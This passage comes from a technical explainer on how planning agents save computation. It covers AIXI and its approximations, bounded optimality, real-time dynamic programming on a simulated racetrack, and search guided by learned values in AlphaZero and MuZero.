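A table of values would solve the lever problem with 120 evaluations, one for each combination of three states of knowledge (A pays, B pays or not yet known), two actions and 20 pulls. AIXI's formula does not merge histories into states like this. In general it can't, because two histories that look alike today may differ under some hypothesis tomorrow. Hutter notes that every state occurs at most once in the agent's lifetime. In his example, an agent with a video camera exchanges some 65,000 bits with its environment at each step. The number of possible exchanges in a single step has nearly 20,000 digits, whereas the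 agent lives for only about 4 billion steps.

Exponential search would be an obstacle even if the agent knew exactly how its environment worked. But the search is finite, so a fast enough computer could in principle finish it.

Prediction is a different kind of obstacle, because no computer, however fast, could do it exactly. To add up the weights, the agent has to know which programs produce the right output. Some programs run for ever without producing anything, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can identify them all. By running more programs for longer, a computer could keep raising its estimate of the total weight toward the true figure, but it would never know how far off it still was. This problem arises even with a horizon of one step. The lever example avoids it because there are only two hypotheses and both are easy to compute.

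Because AIXI is incomputable, Hutter also defines AIXItl, which limits programs to length *l* and running time *t* per step. It considers programs that choose actions themselves and estimate how much reward they will earn. Before using a program, AIXItl looks for a proof that the program never overestimates its own value. At each step it runs the programs with such a proof and follows the one with the highest estimate. Hutter proves that AIXItl is at least as good, in a precise sense, as any other agent within the same limits.

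The computation time at each step is of the order of *t* × 2^*l*, where 2^*l* is the number of programs of length *l*. Even a limit of 1,000 bits, about as much as a sentence of 125 characters, multiplies *t* by a number with 302 digits. The horizon does not appear in this expression because each program can set how far it looks ahead.

### Sampling the futures

A planner can also save work by looking at a sample of futures. Michael Kearns, Yishay Mansour and Andrew Ng (2002) describe such a planner in *A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes*. It needs only a simulator. For each action, it samples a fixed number of outcomes, then repeats the process from each outcome until it reaches the horizon. It then averages over outcomes and maximises over actions as usual.

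Planning time does not depend on the number of states, so a world with 10²⁰ states, about as many as backgammon has, takes no longer than a world with ten. But planning time still grows exponentially with the horizon. With two actions, five samples of each and 20 steps, the tree has 10²⁰ endings. Kearns, Mansour and Ng also proved that no planner that relies only on a simulator can avoid exponential growth in every case. For example, the only reward may lie at the end of one of about a million possible sequences of 20 actions, and a planner with no other information has to try them until it finds the right one.

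Most environments offer clues, and Veness and colleagues assumed this when they built the first practical approximation of AIXI. They had to replace both halves of the formula.

For prediction, "A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation" replaces the set of all programs with a much smaller set of models that predict the next bit of experience from the most recent bits. Context tree weighting, a method from data compression, averages over all these models efficiently and gives simpler ones more weight. The agent can still learn from scratch, but it cannot learn a pattern that none of its models can express.

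The program plans with Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates one future at a time and builds a tree of the futures it has tried. Each point in the tree holds an estimate of the return from there. Later simulations favour actions that have done well so far, but still try the others occasionally. With enough simulations, the estimates converge to the values that exhaustive planning would give. If time runs out, the agent acts on the estimates it has. During each simulation, the program also updates its predictions as though the simulated percepts had really arrived, so its estimates can include the benefit of what it would learn from an action.

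AIXI uses the reward only to rank futures, while this program also uses rewards from earlier simulations to help choose which futures to examine next.

The program learned several small games by trial and error, without being told the rules. They included noughts and crosses, Kuhn poker (which uses three cards), and a version of Pac-Man in which the player sees only part of the maze. These results show that the theory can lead to a working design. However, the games are tiny compared with the problem facing Hutter's agent with a camera, and the convergence guarantee gives little indication of how good the estimates are after a realistic number of simulations.

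### Predicting its own behaviour

Elliot Catt and colleagues (2023) proposed a different way to reduce computation in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*. Their agent, Self-AIXI, keeps AIXI's predictions about the environment and adds predictions about its own future actions. It learns to predict its actions by observing them, just as it learns about the environment. To choose an action, it estimates how much reward will follow if it takes that action now and then behaves as it predicts it will.

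Self-AIXI therefore maximises over the next action only and averages over everything after it. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) describes this agent as a way to approximate AIXI's policy without exhaustive search. An average is far easier to estimate than a long chain of alternating maxima and averages. If returns lie between 0 and 1, the average of 10,000 simulated futures will usually be within 0.01 of the true average, no matter how long each future is.

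Suppose Self-AIXI faces the two levers and expects to make its second pull at random. Pulling A first is then worth 0.8 × 1.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 1.3, and pulling B first is worth 0.7. It chooses A, as AIXI would, but both values are too low because it will know which lever pays by the second pull and will choose that one. After enough rounds it learns to expect this of itself, and the values rise to the correct 1.8 and 1.2. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) explain in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* that the agent can learn to recognise this pattern of improvement in its past actions and predict that it will continue.

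Catt and colleagues argued that Self-AIXI eventually does as well as AIXI, but their proof relies on strong assumptions. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024) identify two in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*. The first is that the agent's true policy is among those it considers when predicting itself. This is hard to arrange because the policy depends on the predictions, which must already include that policy among the possibilities. Wyeth and colleagues solve this with a *reflective oracle*, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult the same device. The second assumption is that the agent's predictions are reasonable even for situations it never enters. They note that nobody has shown this for any particular set of policies and environments.

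The second assumption could fail. Suppose that in every round the agent can either pull a lever that gives a reward of 1 or go through a door. Behind the door, one lever gives a reward of 10 and another gives nothing. The agent knows all this, but it has never been through the door, and it gives itself only a 5% chance of pulling the right lever there. It therefore expects a reward of 0.5 from going through the door, so it stays outside and takes the reward of 1. If it went in, it would pull the right lever at once, but it never goes in and so never corrects its prediction. Maximising over two steps would solve the problem, but the problem would return if there were a second door behind the first.

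Meulemans and colleagues prove that a similar failure can be permanent. They study agents that plan a fixed number of steps ahead and rely on self-prediction after that. For some environment and some choice of the universal machine that sets the hypotheses' weights, these agents never converge to optimal planning, so learned self-prediction cannot always replace search.

Random exploration can solve this problem. If the agent acts at random on 1% of its steps, it will sometimes go through the door, pull the lever that gives a reward of 10 and find out what it does there. Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, prove that Self-AIXI with this kind of exploration comes within any chosen margin of the optimum in the long run, without the assumption about situations it never enters. They still assume that the agent's true policy is among those it considers. The margin can't be zero,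 because the agent never stops taking random actions.

Kim and Lee also describe an agent, AIQI, that has no model of the environment. It uses its past experience to predict the return from each available action, and usually takes the action with the highest prediction. It only needs to predict the return over a finite number of steps. With a discount rate of 0.9, for example, the first 44 steps account for all but 1% of the largest possible return. AIQI compares a vast range of rules for predicting returns, as AIXI compares programs, and gives more weight to those that have predicted well. Kim and Lee prove that it too becomes nearly optimal, provided that its set of rules includes the correct one. AIQI never simulates a future, so even in theory an agent can get close to the maximum reward without planning.

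AIQI is still impractical. Its predictions require a calculation as idealised as AIXI's, and its long-run guarantee does not limit how many mistakes the agent makes first.

### The best program for a given machine

All these agents take AIXI or the optimal policy as their standard. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, think this is the wrong standard for a real machine because it ignores the time thinking takes. A *perfectly rational* agent always takes the action with the highest expected value, which no real agent can do in a complicated environment. AI researchers had often settled for what Russell and Subramanian call *calculative rationality*, which means eventually working out what the right action would have been at the start. A chess program with this property finds the best move, but it may take 10⁵⁰ times too long and lose on time.

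An obvious remedy is to have the agent choose its computations as carefully as its moves. Russell and Subramanian object that choosing the best computations also takes computation, and is often a harder problem than choosing the move. They propose to optimise the program as a whole. An agent is *bounded optimal* if its program l satisfies

l = arg max V(l, M, E)

where M is the machine, E is the set of environments the agent may face, and V is the expected value of what happens when the program runs on that machine. The maximum is over all programs that the machine can run. An ordinary computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold only a finite number of programs. Under tournament rules, at least one of them must have the best expected results at chess. By definition the machine can run that program, which is more than anyone can say of AIXI.

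In one of their examples, the best decision rule depends on the deadline as well as on the quality of the decisions. A program can use three rules. The first takes 2 seconds and gives decisions worth 0.2, the second takes 5 seconds and gives 0.5, and the third takes 7 seconds and gives 0.7. The deadline is equally likely to arrive at any moment in the next 10 seconds. The 7-second rule finishes in time 30% of the time, so using it alone is worth 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The 5-second rule finishes in time half the time, so it is worth 0.25. If the agent knew it had 8 seconds, it should use the 7-second rule.

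In Russell and Subramanian's account, the designer uses a measure of value to judge the agent, but the agent need not represent that measure explicitly. A bounded-optimal program, meaning one that scores as well as possible by that measure on a given machine, might therefore plan, follow fixed rules or maximise a reward that differs from the designer's goal. *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* similarly finds that a different reward can make up for an agent's limits.

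By this standard, AIXItl is optimal in an odd sense. It does at least as well as every agent that keeps within the limits *t* and *l*, but it needs far more time than *t* to do so. A designer whose machine allows only *t* could not choose it.

The weakness of bounded optimality is that it defines the best program without identifying it. Russell and Subramanian say they cannot yet name the best chess program for an 8-megabyte computer. They can construct optimal programs for simpler tasks, such as sorting mail by machine, where each decision is independent of the others and the designer already knows how long each rule takes and how well it works. For harder tasks, a designer still needs a way to search among programs.

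They also suspect that designs based on calculative rationality are poor starting points, though they admit they have not proved it. The program of Veness and colleagues is some evidence against this, since it began as an approximation of an uncomputable ideal and learned to play games. But nobody has shown that it makes the best use of the machine it runs on, and it was made workable by restricting its set of models and searching selectively.

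### AIXI as an upper bound

Hutter and other researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, now use AIXI mainly to think about the limits of intelligence. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) examines how AI might progress from roughly human level to surpassing large organisations of experts. It places both levels on a scale called the Legg–Hutter score, which is an agent's average reward across all computable tasks, with simpler tasks counting for more. AIXI has the highest possible score by definition, and any system people can build must score lower.

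AIXI ranks highest when reward is averaged across environments, but it does not earn the most reward in every one. Genewein and colleagues accept that a specialised system may beat it on a narrow set of tests. AIXI also does not always learn to act well in its own environment, because it stops experimenting once it expects an experiment to lose more reward than it gains, and it can stay wrong about actions it no longer tries. Kim and Lee cite a 2011 proof that any agent that never acts at random, including AIXI, does badly in some environment. On a scale from 0 to 1, its value there keeps falling nearly 0.25 short of the best possible.

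The score also depends on the programming language used to measure program length. Any universal language can imitate any other with a program of fixed length, so the choice matters little in the long run. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that it may matter in practice. A hypothesis that is 20 bits longer in one language than in another starts with about a millionth of the weight it would have in the other, and a short-lived agent may never gather enough evidence to compensate. They also mention the objection that an average over all computable worlds is the wrong measure for a system that has to be useful in this one. A designer could restrict the set of worlds, but only by making stronger assumptions about what the agent will encounter.

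AIXI also cannot be part of any world it considers. Its hypotheses cover only computable environments, and AIXI itself is not computable, so it has no accurate hypothesis for a world that contains another AIXI. Meulemans and colleagues address this with agents that predict themselves and their surroundings together, but no computer can run these agents exactly either.

Within these limits, AIXI is of some use as an upper bound. It shows that a single definition can cover learning, planning and exploration, and it gives researchers a fixed standard to compare less powerful agents with. Genewein and colleagues draw on work on Self-AIXI and AIQI to argue that prediction could, in principle, replace most of AIXI's search. They see this as some support for training large predictive systems and then adding explicit planning, although they call their case incomplete.

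The bound is much less helpful for deciding which futures a real agent should consider. Genewein and colleagues write that adding computing power to brute-force search fails in nearly every realistic problem, including chess. In their account, progress has come from searching more efficiently, with better initial assumptions, simplified models and learned estimates of value that let a planner stop searching before it reaches the end of a future.

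## A simulated racetrack, where the goal shows which states matter

A planner can also save computation by using the goal to choose which states to evaluate. *Learning to act using real-time dynamic programming* (Barto, Bradtke and Singh, 1995) introduced a method that does this, and a simulated racetrack shows roughly how much computation it saves.

In Sutton and Barto's version, an agent drives a car round a bend and tries to cross the finish line in as few steps as possible. A state is the car's position and velocity. The reward is −1 for every step until the car crosses the line, with no discounting, so a faster run has a higher return. A car that hits the edge of the track restarts from a standstill at a random point on the starting line, and the steps it has already taken still count. The agent has a complete model of the car and the track, so it can do all its planning in simulation.

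The car has no speed limit, so the number of conceivable states is infinite, but a car that starts from rest at the starting line of a finite track can reach only 9,115 of them. The goal narrows these to 599 *relevant states*, the ones the car can reach from the starting line while driving optimally. For example, an optimal driver never creeps along the outside of the bend. Sutton and Barto estimated the number of relevant states by simulating 10 million optimal *episodes*, or runs from start to finish, and counting the states the car visited. The agent's policy needs to be optimal only in those 599 states, and its behaviour in the other 8,516 doesn't matter.

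### Two ways of choosing what to update

*Value iteration*, a standard form of dynamic programming, updates every state in turn and then starts again, until a full sweep changes hardly anything. Real-time dynamic programming updates only the states that the car passes through:

1. Place the car at a random point on the starting line.
2. For each possible action, add the reward to the average estimated value of the states that may follow.
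3. Store the highest of these totals as the new estimate for the current state.
4. Take the action with the highest total, let chance pick one of its possible outcomes, and return to step 2 unless the car has finished.

The agent repeats this for thousands of episodes. Both methods use the same update, which applies the Bellman optimality equation to the current estimates.

Every estimate starts at zero. On the first step, the agent changes the estimate for the car's current state to −1 + 0 = −1, which makes that state look worse than any it has not yet visited. In early episodes, this leads the car to keep trying new states without any added randomness. As the estimates fall toward the true values, the car settles on the fast routes.

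Sutton and Barto averaged the results of 25 runs of each method. Both methods produced policies that took 14 to 15 steps to finish. Value iteration needed 252,784 updates, about 28 for each state, and real-time dynamic programming needed 127,600. Real-time dynamic programming updated about 80% of the states ten times or fewer, including about 290 that it never updated, and it updated about 140 states more than 100 times.

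Halving the number of updates overstates the real-time method's advantage, because the two methods used different stopping tests. Value iteration ran until no value changed by as much as 0.0001 in a sweep, while the real-time method ran until the car's average finishing time levelled off. A policy can be right long before the values behind it are exact. When Sutton and Barto ran many test episodes after each sweep, they found that value iteration had a near-optimal policy after 15 sweeps, or 136,725 updates. The real-time method used only about 7% fewer updates than that. But value iteration doesn't normally include such tests, and they take a good deal of computation. The real-time method can test its policy with almost no extra computation, because it already drives the car as it learns.

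Fifteen sweeps over only the 599 relevant states would take fewer than 9,000 updates. No planner can limit itself to those states from the start, because identifying them requires the optimal policies. It has to use some of its updates to rule out the other states.

### When it is safe to ignore a state

Most methods that learn from the states they visit can guarantee an optimal policy only if they keep returning to every state, including those that turn out to be irrelevant. Barto and colleagues proved that real-time dynamic programming is an exception. It converges to a policy that is optimal in every relevant state, even if it never visits some of the others, provided that four conditions hold:

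- *The finish has a starting value of zero.* Nothing more can happen after the car crosses the line, so this is also its true value.
- *Some policy is certain to reach the finish from every starting point.* If every policy risked getting the car stuck for good, it might collect −1 for ever, and the estimates would have no finite value to settle on.
- *Every step before the finish has a negative reward.* If driving in circles cost nothing, the agent could do it for ever without any estimate changing. At −1 per step, each lap lowers the estimates along the loop until some other way looks better.
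- *No starting estimate is below the true value.* On the racetrack, zero is always high enough, because no state has a positive value.

The last condition makes it safe to ignore states. An update adds known rewards to existing estimates. If none of those estimates is too low, the new one can't be too low either, so every estimate stays at or above the true value. Suppose the values along one route have settled at a total of −14, and a different first move has an estimate of −16 after only a few updates. The true value of that move is −16 or worse, and more updates could lower the estimate but never raise it above −14, so the agent loses nothing by neglecting the move.

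A starting value that is too low gives no such protection. Suppose a robot must get from S to the goal, G. It can go directly, for a reward of −5, or through M, for a reward of −1 on each of two steps. The best return from S is therefore −2, and the true value of M is −1.

| Starting estimate for M | Direct route | Route through M | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | −5 + 0 = −5 | −1 − 10 = −11 | Goes directly every time and never visits M |
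| 0 | −5 + 0 = −5 | −1 + 0 = −1 | Visits M, corrects its value to −1 and settles on the best route |

With the pessimistic estimate, the robot never collects the evidence that would correct it. The optimistic estimate can also be wrong, but the robot corrects it by acting on it. If the step from M to G really had a reward of −10, the robot would go through M once, lower its estimate to −10 and take the direct route from then on.

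A slightly pessimistic estimate may do no harm. If M started at −3, the route through it would be estimated at −4, which is still better than −5. *Lazy Heuristic Search for Solving POMDPs with Expensive-to-Compute Belief Transitions* (2025) notes that related search methods still have a limit on how far from optimal their result can be when the estimates are too pessimistic. For example, if no estimate exaggerates the remaining penalty by more than half, the chosen route's total penalty is at most 1.5 times that of the best route.

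Zero is a safe but uninformative starting value, and designers often know enough to choose a better one. In lecture slides on *Planning and Optimization*, Helmert and Röger use a grid on which the agent sometimes gets stuck in a cell. They count costs instead of rewards, so an optimistic estimate is one that is too low. Each cell's estimate starts as the number of steps needed to reach the goal if the agent never got stuck. In one cell, 6 steps from the goal, the agent has a 60% chance of staying put. The first update there raises the estimate to 1 + 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 5 = 6.6, and if the agent is still there on the next step, the estimate rises to 6.96. After 16 episodes, the estimate for the starting cell has risen from 7 to 8.5, while several cells still have their initial values.

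The theorem applies to tasks without discounting. With discounting, the optimal policy may never reach the goal. *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning* (Georgiev, Timperi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that starts at position 0 in a row numbered 0 to 5, with the goal at 5. A step from position 0 costs 1, a step from position 1 costs 2, and so on, so the whole journey costs 15 before discounting. Trying to move left from position 0 leaves the robot there and costs 1 each time. With a discount rate of 0.9, the total discounted cost is 10 for staying put forever and about 11.4 for travelling to the goal, so the optimal policy never leaves position 0. A planner that focuses on relevant states would then focus only on that position.

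### Focused and unfocused updates on random tasks

The racetrack is only one small problem. Sutton and Barto also compared focused and unfocused updates on randomly generated tasks, each with 1,000 states and two actions per state. Each action led to one of *b* equally likely next states, and each step had a 10% chance of ending the episode. The average reward for each transition came from a bell curve centred on zero.

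One planner cycled through all states and actions. The other simulated episodes from a fixed starting state and updated only the states and actions it encountered. It took the action that looked best 90% of the time and chose at random the other 10%. At intervals, Sutton and Barto paused the planning and calculated how much reward the agent would get from the starting state if it followed its current estimates. They averaged the results over 200 tasks for each of three values of *b* (1, 3 and 10).

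The focused planner improved faster at first in every case, but the unfocused one did better in the end. By then the states near the start had correct values, so updating them again achieved nothing, while the neglected states still had errors. The early advantage was greatest when *b* was 1. Each state then has at most two successors, so three steps from the start can lead to at most eight states, and the focused planner soon works out their values. When *b* is 10, a state can have 20 successors, so three steps would be enough to reach up to 8,000 states. The task has only 1,000, so almost all of them are close to the start and the focused planner can skip very few.

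On tasks with 10,000 states and *b* at 1, the focused planner's advantage was large and lasted for much of the experiment. Sutton and Barto take this as a sign that focusing matters most in large problems where the agent visits only a small part of the world. They add that the results are not conclusive, because the random tasks were all generated in one way. Focusing on a few likely states helps less in real problems where events outside the agent's control can lead from any state to many others. A lift controller, for example, can't predict who will press a button next.

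### Improving on the original method

Real-time dynamic programming keeps updating states whose values are already correct, and it has no rule for when to stop. Helmert and Röger describe a popular remedy from 2003 that labels states as solved. A state is labelled solved when another update would barely change its value or the values of any unsolved states that the current policy can reach from it. Episodes end when they reach a solved state, and planning ends when the starting state is solved. *Solving Constrained Stochastic Shortest Path Problems with Scalarisation* (2025) counts this method, along with others that update only a promising subset of states, among the best for reaching a goal at the lowest average cost.

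Focusing can also help an agent that has to learn its model as it goes. It can repeatedly solve the whole model as the model improves, or it can look one step ahead and update only the states it meets. Efroni, Merlis and colleagues proved in *Tight Regret Bounds for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Greedy Policies* (2019) that looking one step ahead gives an equally good guarantee on how much reward the agent loses while it learns. It also divides the computation by the number of states. The guarantee concerns the worst case, so an agent that solves its whole model might still do better on a particular task.

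But focusing on the states near the current policy isn't always the fastest approach. Georgiev and colleagues tested a learner that had no model and updated its estimates after each move, using small grids where every move succeeded. On a representative grid, a learner that always took the best-looking action found the correct value of the starting state in 0.17 seconds, sooner than learners that explored more, but it never found the correct values of all the states. A learner that explored on 90% of its moves found them all every time, though it took almost three times as long to find the starting state's value.

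Dijkstra's algorithm, a classic way of finding shortest paths, was much faster than both. A version that first explored the whole grid took about 0.0025 seconds, including the exploration. The greedy learner took about 70 times as long to get the starting value right, and about 135 times as long to complete its full run. Dijkstra's algorithm works outward from the goal in order of shortest-path distance, so each value is final as soon as it is calculated. Choosing a good order for the updates can save far more time than leaving states out. Update order may also have affected the racetrack comparison, because Sutton and Barto paid no special attention to the order in which value iteration updated the states, and say that another order might have been faster.

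The method depends on every action having only one possible outcome. When Georgiev and colleagues made one move in a thousand go astray, Dijkstra's algorithm no longer applied. The greedy learner still found the right value for the starting state in every run, but its test journeys on the same grid took anywhere from 64 to 27,731 steps. An unlucky move probably sometimes carried it off its usual route into states whose values it had hardly updated. A learner that explored on a quarter of its moves never needed more than 66 steps. A state that an optimal driver reaches only through bad luck is still relevant by definition, but a planner that learns from simulated episodes will rarely visit it.

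Relevant states also differ in how much depends on them. *Focus of Attention in Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Bulitko and Greiner, 2007) describes someone who buys a car to resell it, choosing first the condition of the engine, then the size and then the colour. The buyer may have to decide in any of seven states. A policy that is right in six of them but picks a poor engine earns 30. A policy that is right only about the engine earns 1,000, and the best possible policy earns 1,030. An agent that aimed to be right in as many states as possible would prefer the policy worth 30 to the one worth 1,000. The reward can therefore show an agent which decisions deserve the most care, as well as which states it can ignore.

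### Planning in advance and planning on the spot

In the racetrack experiment, the agent plans before it needs the results, which Sutton and Barto call *background planning*. It uses simulated experience to improve its values or its policy for many states, and looks up the answer when it has to act. In *decision-time planning*, the agent starts planning when it reaches a state and stops when it has chosen one action. It then usually discards most of what it has worked out, which matters little if it is unlikely to see the same state again soon.

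Decision-time planning is even more focused, with all computation spent on the present state and what may follow it. A chess program can't store a value for every possible position, but it can store values for the millions of positions it reaches while looking ahead from one. Sutton and Barto argue that deeper search gives better moves because it concentrates updates on positions that may come up soon. The updates are the same one-step updates used in any other planning.

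Whether an agent should plan on the spot or in the background depends largely on how much time it has. A chess program may have minutes to plan each move, but a robot that has to react in a fraction of a second is generally better off planning in the background. An agent can use real-time dynamic programming for either, since it can run simulated episodes beforehand and also update the states just ahead of it before each real move.

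Decision-time planning has an advantage when the goal changes. If someone unplugs the fast charger in the corridor, a robot that relies on a table of values will keep going there until it has recalculated the table, while a robot that plans at each step can turn round as soon as its model includes the change. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) lists this flexibility as a strength of decision-time planning, along with the ability to use extra computing power. It also mentions a weakness, which is that errors in the model affect each new decision.

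Recent experiments with language models show that planning on the spot can work badly when the environment keeps changing. *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (2025) tested them in games that carried on while they were reasoning. As the time pressure increased, the score of an agent that always planned fell from 0.92 to 0.05. The score of an agent that combined a slow planning process with a fast one, which could see the latest state of the game and adjust the plan, fell only from 0.90 to 0.58. *Realtime-Bench* (2026) uses the example of Tetris, in which a player has time to compare placements while a piece is high above the stack but must decide quickly as it gets close.

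An agent can also learn when planning is worth the time. In *When to Plan*, Labiosa and Hanna (2026) gave an agent a fast reactive policy and a slower planner with a perfect model. The fast policy had learned by imitating the planner on half of the test tasks, and was unreliable on the rest. Each action took one unit of time, and working out each step of a plan took another half unit. The agent's reward was −1 for each unit of time, whether it was planning or acting. It chose between reacting and making a short, medium or long plan, using information about how far away the goal was, what it had done recently and how uncertain the fast policy was.

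| Task | Learned choice | Always react | Best fixed length of plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing boxes onto targets | 24.3 | 133.0 | 44.7 |
| Finding a key and opening a door | 25.1 | 135.2 | 27.2 |
| Moving a robot arm round obstacles | 12.2 | 132.4 | 30.0 |
| Crossing a maze | 19.3 | 56.2 | 24.5 |
| Steering to a target | 39.6 | 140.8 | 41.2 |

The learned choice had the lowest average time, including time spent planning, on all five tasks, though only narrowly on two. When Labiosa and Hanna made planning take longer, the agent reacted more often, even in some situations where the fast policy was poor. When they made 10% of the actions random, or added a comparable amount of noise, the share of reactions rose from about 45% to 70% and the share of long plans fell from about 20% to 5%. The agent carried out each plan to the end without checking it, so errors had more time to build up in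 a long plan.

Russell and Subramanian had objected that choosing what to compute takes computation too. Here the choice takes little computation, because it needs no search and the agent learns it in advance from the same reward. The experiment is still a favourable case, because the model is accurate and the environment doesn't change while the agent plans.

In a further test on three of the tasks, the agent planned where its fast policy was uncertain, and the fast policy kept learning from those plans. By the end of training, the agent had stopped planning.

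## AlphaZero and MuZero, search guided by learned values

Value iteration could sweep through the racetrack's 9,115 reachable states, but no computer can do that for chess. In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950), the mathematician Claude Shannon used a figure of about 30 legal moves in a typical position, so one move by each side gives roughly 1,000 possibilities, and a 40-move game can go about 10¹²⁰ ways. He wrote that a machine examining one game per microsecond would need more than 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move, though his own figures come to about 10¹⁰⁶ years. Listing the right move for every position in a table was also impractical, because there are about 10⁴³ positions.

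Every position still has an exact value, which is 1 if White can force a win, 0 if either side can force a draw, and −1 if Black can force a win. A machine that had these values would only have to look one move ahead. Shannon imagined two players who knew them and would look at the pieces for a moment before one resigned or they agreed to a draw.

Nobody knows the exact values of chess positions, so Shannon proposed stopping the search early and estimating them. His sample formula counts 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn. It subtracts half a point for each weak pawn and adds a tenth of a point for each legal move. The king counts 200, so checkmate outweighs everything else. The program looks a few moves ahead, applies the formula to the positions it reaches, and assumes each side will choose its best move.

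Looking three moves ahead for each side still takes about a billion evaluations, or more than 16 minutes per move at one microsecond each. The results are also poor if the search stops mid-exchange, for example when one side has just taken a queen and the other is about to recapture. Shannon therefore wanted the program to follow forcing lines until the position was quiet, and to skip moves that looked pointless. He cited an experiment by the psychologist Adriaan de Groot in which a chess master, thinking aloud, considered only 44 positions before choosing a move.

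Shannon's formula put human knowledge of chess into the value function, where Sutton and Barto say it belongs, but his program couldn't correct the formula. He suggested that a second program might adjust the formula's numbers based on the results of games, though he thought the methods known in 1950 were not very practical.

### Learning the evaluation from results

AlphaZero, which reached its full form in 2018, learns to evaluate positions entirely from the results of games. In *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues gave it the rules of each game and a neural network with random weights, and let it play against itself.

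The network takes a position and outputs v, an estimate of the game's result, and p, a probability for each move, which serves as a first guess at the policy. The only reward comes at the end of the game, and is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Because there is no discounting, the return from every position in a game is the final result, z.

Suppose the network gives a position a value of 0.2 and the player to move goes on to win. The squared error is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64, and training shifts the estimate upward. If players win 60% of games from positions like this one, draw 30% and lose 10%, the average squared error is smallest when the estimate is 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5, the expected return. A blunder in a game that the player wins anyway gets undeserved credit, but over many games these errors tend to cancel out.

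The full quantity that training reduces is:

l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

The middle term trains the move probabilities, p. Before each move AlphaZero runs a search, and π is the share of the search that went to each move. The term is smallest when p matches π, so the network learns to propose, without searching, the moves that the search found by looking ahead. The last term discourages extreme values of the network's settings, θ, and c controls how strongly it does so.

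A better network directs the search to better moves, and training on the search results improves the network further. Silver and colleagues report that AlphaZero overtook the chess engine Stockfish after 4 hours of training, but generating the games took 5,000 specialised Google chips.

### One round of the search

AlphaZero uses Monte Carlo tree search, as the program of Veness and colleagues does. Each simulation has four steps:

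1. *Select.* Start from the present position and follow the move with the highest score, then the highest-scoring reply, and so on until reaching a position that is not yet in the tree.
2. *Expand.* Add that position to the tree.
3. *Evaluate.* Use the network to estimate the position's value and the probabilities of the moves from it. If the game is over, use the actual result.
4. *Back up.* Return along the same path and include the new value in the average for each move on it, always from the point of view of the player making the move.

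The score in the first step decides which futures get computation. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, give the formula, with the same constants for board games as AlphaZero:

score(a) = Q(a) + P(a) × √N / (1 + N(a)) × C

Q(a) is the average value found so far after move a, on a scale from 0 for a loss to 1 for a win. P(a) is the probability the network assigns to move a. N(a) is the number of simulations that have tried move a, and N is the total for all moves from this position. C equals 1.25 + log((N + 19,653) / 19,652), so it stays close to 1.25 until the search has run thousands of simulations.

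Here is one selection after 100 simulations, with √N = 10 and C = 1.255:

| Move | Tried, N(a) | Average value, Q(a) | Probability, P(a) | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take a pawn | 60 | 0.58 | 0.5 | 0.103 | 0.683 |
| Castle | 30 | 0.55 | 0.3 | 0.121 | 0.671 |
| Sacrifice a knight | 10 | 0.50 | 0.2 | 0.228 | 0.728 |

The next simulation follows the sacrifice, even though its average is the lowest, because the search has tried it only ten times. If this leads to a position worth 0.1, the sacrifice's average falls to 5.1 / 11, or 0.464, and its score falls to 0.674, so the simulation after that goes back to taking the pawn. If the position is worth 0.9 instead, the score rises to 0.747 and the search looks further into the sacrifice.

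When time runs out, AlphaZero normally plays the move it has tried most often. This is more reliable than choosing the move with the highest average score, which may come from two or three lucky simulations, because a move is tried hundreds of times only if it keeps scoring well.

On the racetrack, the planner could safely ignore a state because its starting estimates were never too low. AlphaZero's network can give a good position too low a value. The bonus helps correct for this by slowly increasing for moves the search hasn't tried recently, but the search may run out of time long before it returns to the right move.

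### AlphaZero against Stockfish

In 2018 AlphaZero searched 60,000 positions a second, while Stockfish searched 60 million and scored them with a formula that people had refined over many years, a distant descendant of Shannon's. Over 1,000 games, with three hours per game and 15 extra seconds per move, AlphaZero won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest. It also won a match when given a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time, so that it examined about one position for every 10,000 that Stockfish did.

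These figures show how selective a search can be, but they don't measure computation. AlphaZero examined fewer futures but did much more computation on each, because it ran a large neural network on every position, while Stockfish used a formula that needed very little. The programs also ran on different hardware, and AlphaZero used four of Google's chips.

Stockfish has since become the stronger design again, partly by adopting a learned evaluation like AlphaZero's. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) describes Stockfish as a classical search with a neural network added to improve its evaluation. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives its April 2026 rating as 3652, against 3444 for Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine based on AlphaZero. With that gap, Stockfish would be expected to take about 77% of the points in games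 between them. Both engines now use learned values, and the remaining difference is how much computation they use on each position.

### A model that never shows the board

AlphaZero's search uses the rules of the game to work out the position after each move, list the legal moves and recognise when the game is over. Few real problems come with such rules. MuZero, introduced by Schrittwieser and colleagues in 2019, learns a model and searches with that instead.

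MuZero's model has three parts. The first converts what the agent has observed, such as the last few board positions, into an internal state, an array of numbers. The second takes an internal state and a possible action, and predicts the reward and the next internal state. The third takes an internal state and estimates its value and the move probabilities. MuZero can search several moves ahead by applying the second part repeatedly, without producing a picture of the board.

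To train its model, MuZero starts from a point in recorded play and gives the model the next five actions. At each step it compares the predicted reward with the real one, the predicted value with the return that followed (or an estimate of it), and the predicted action probabilities with those its search produced. The training does not require the internal state to contain enough information to redraw the board.

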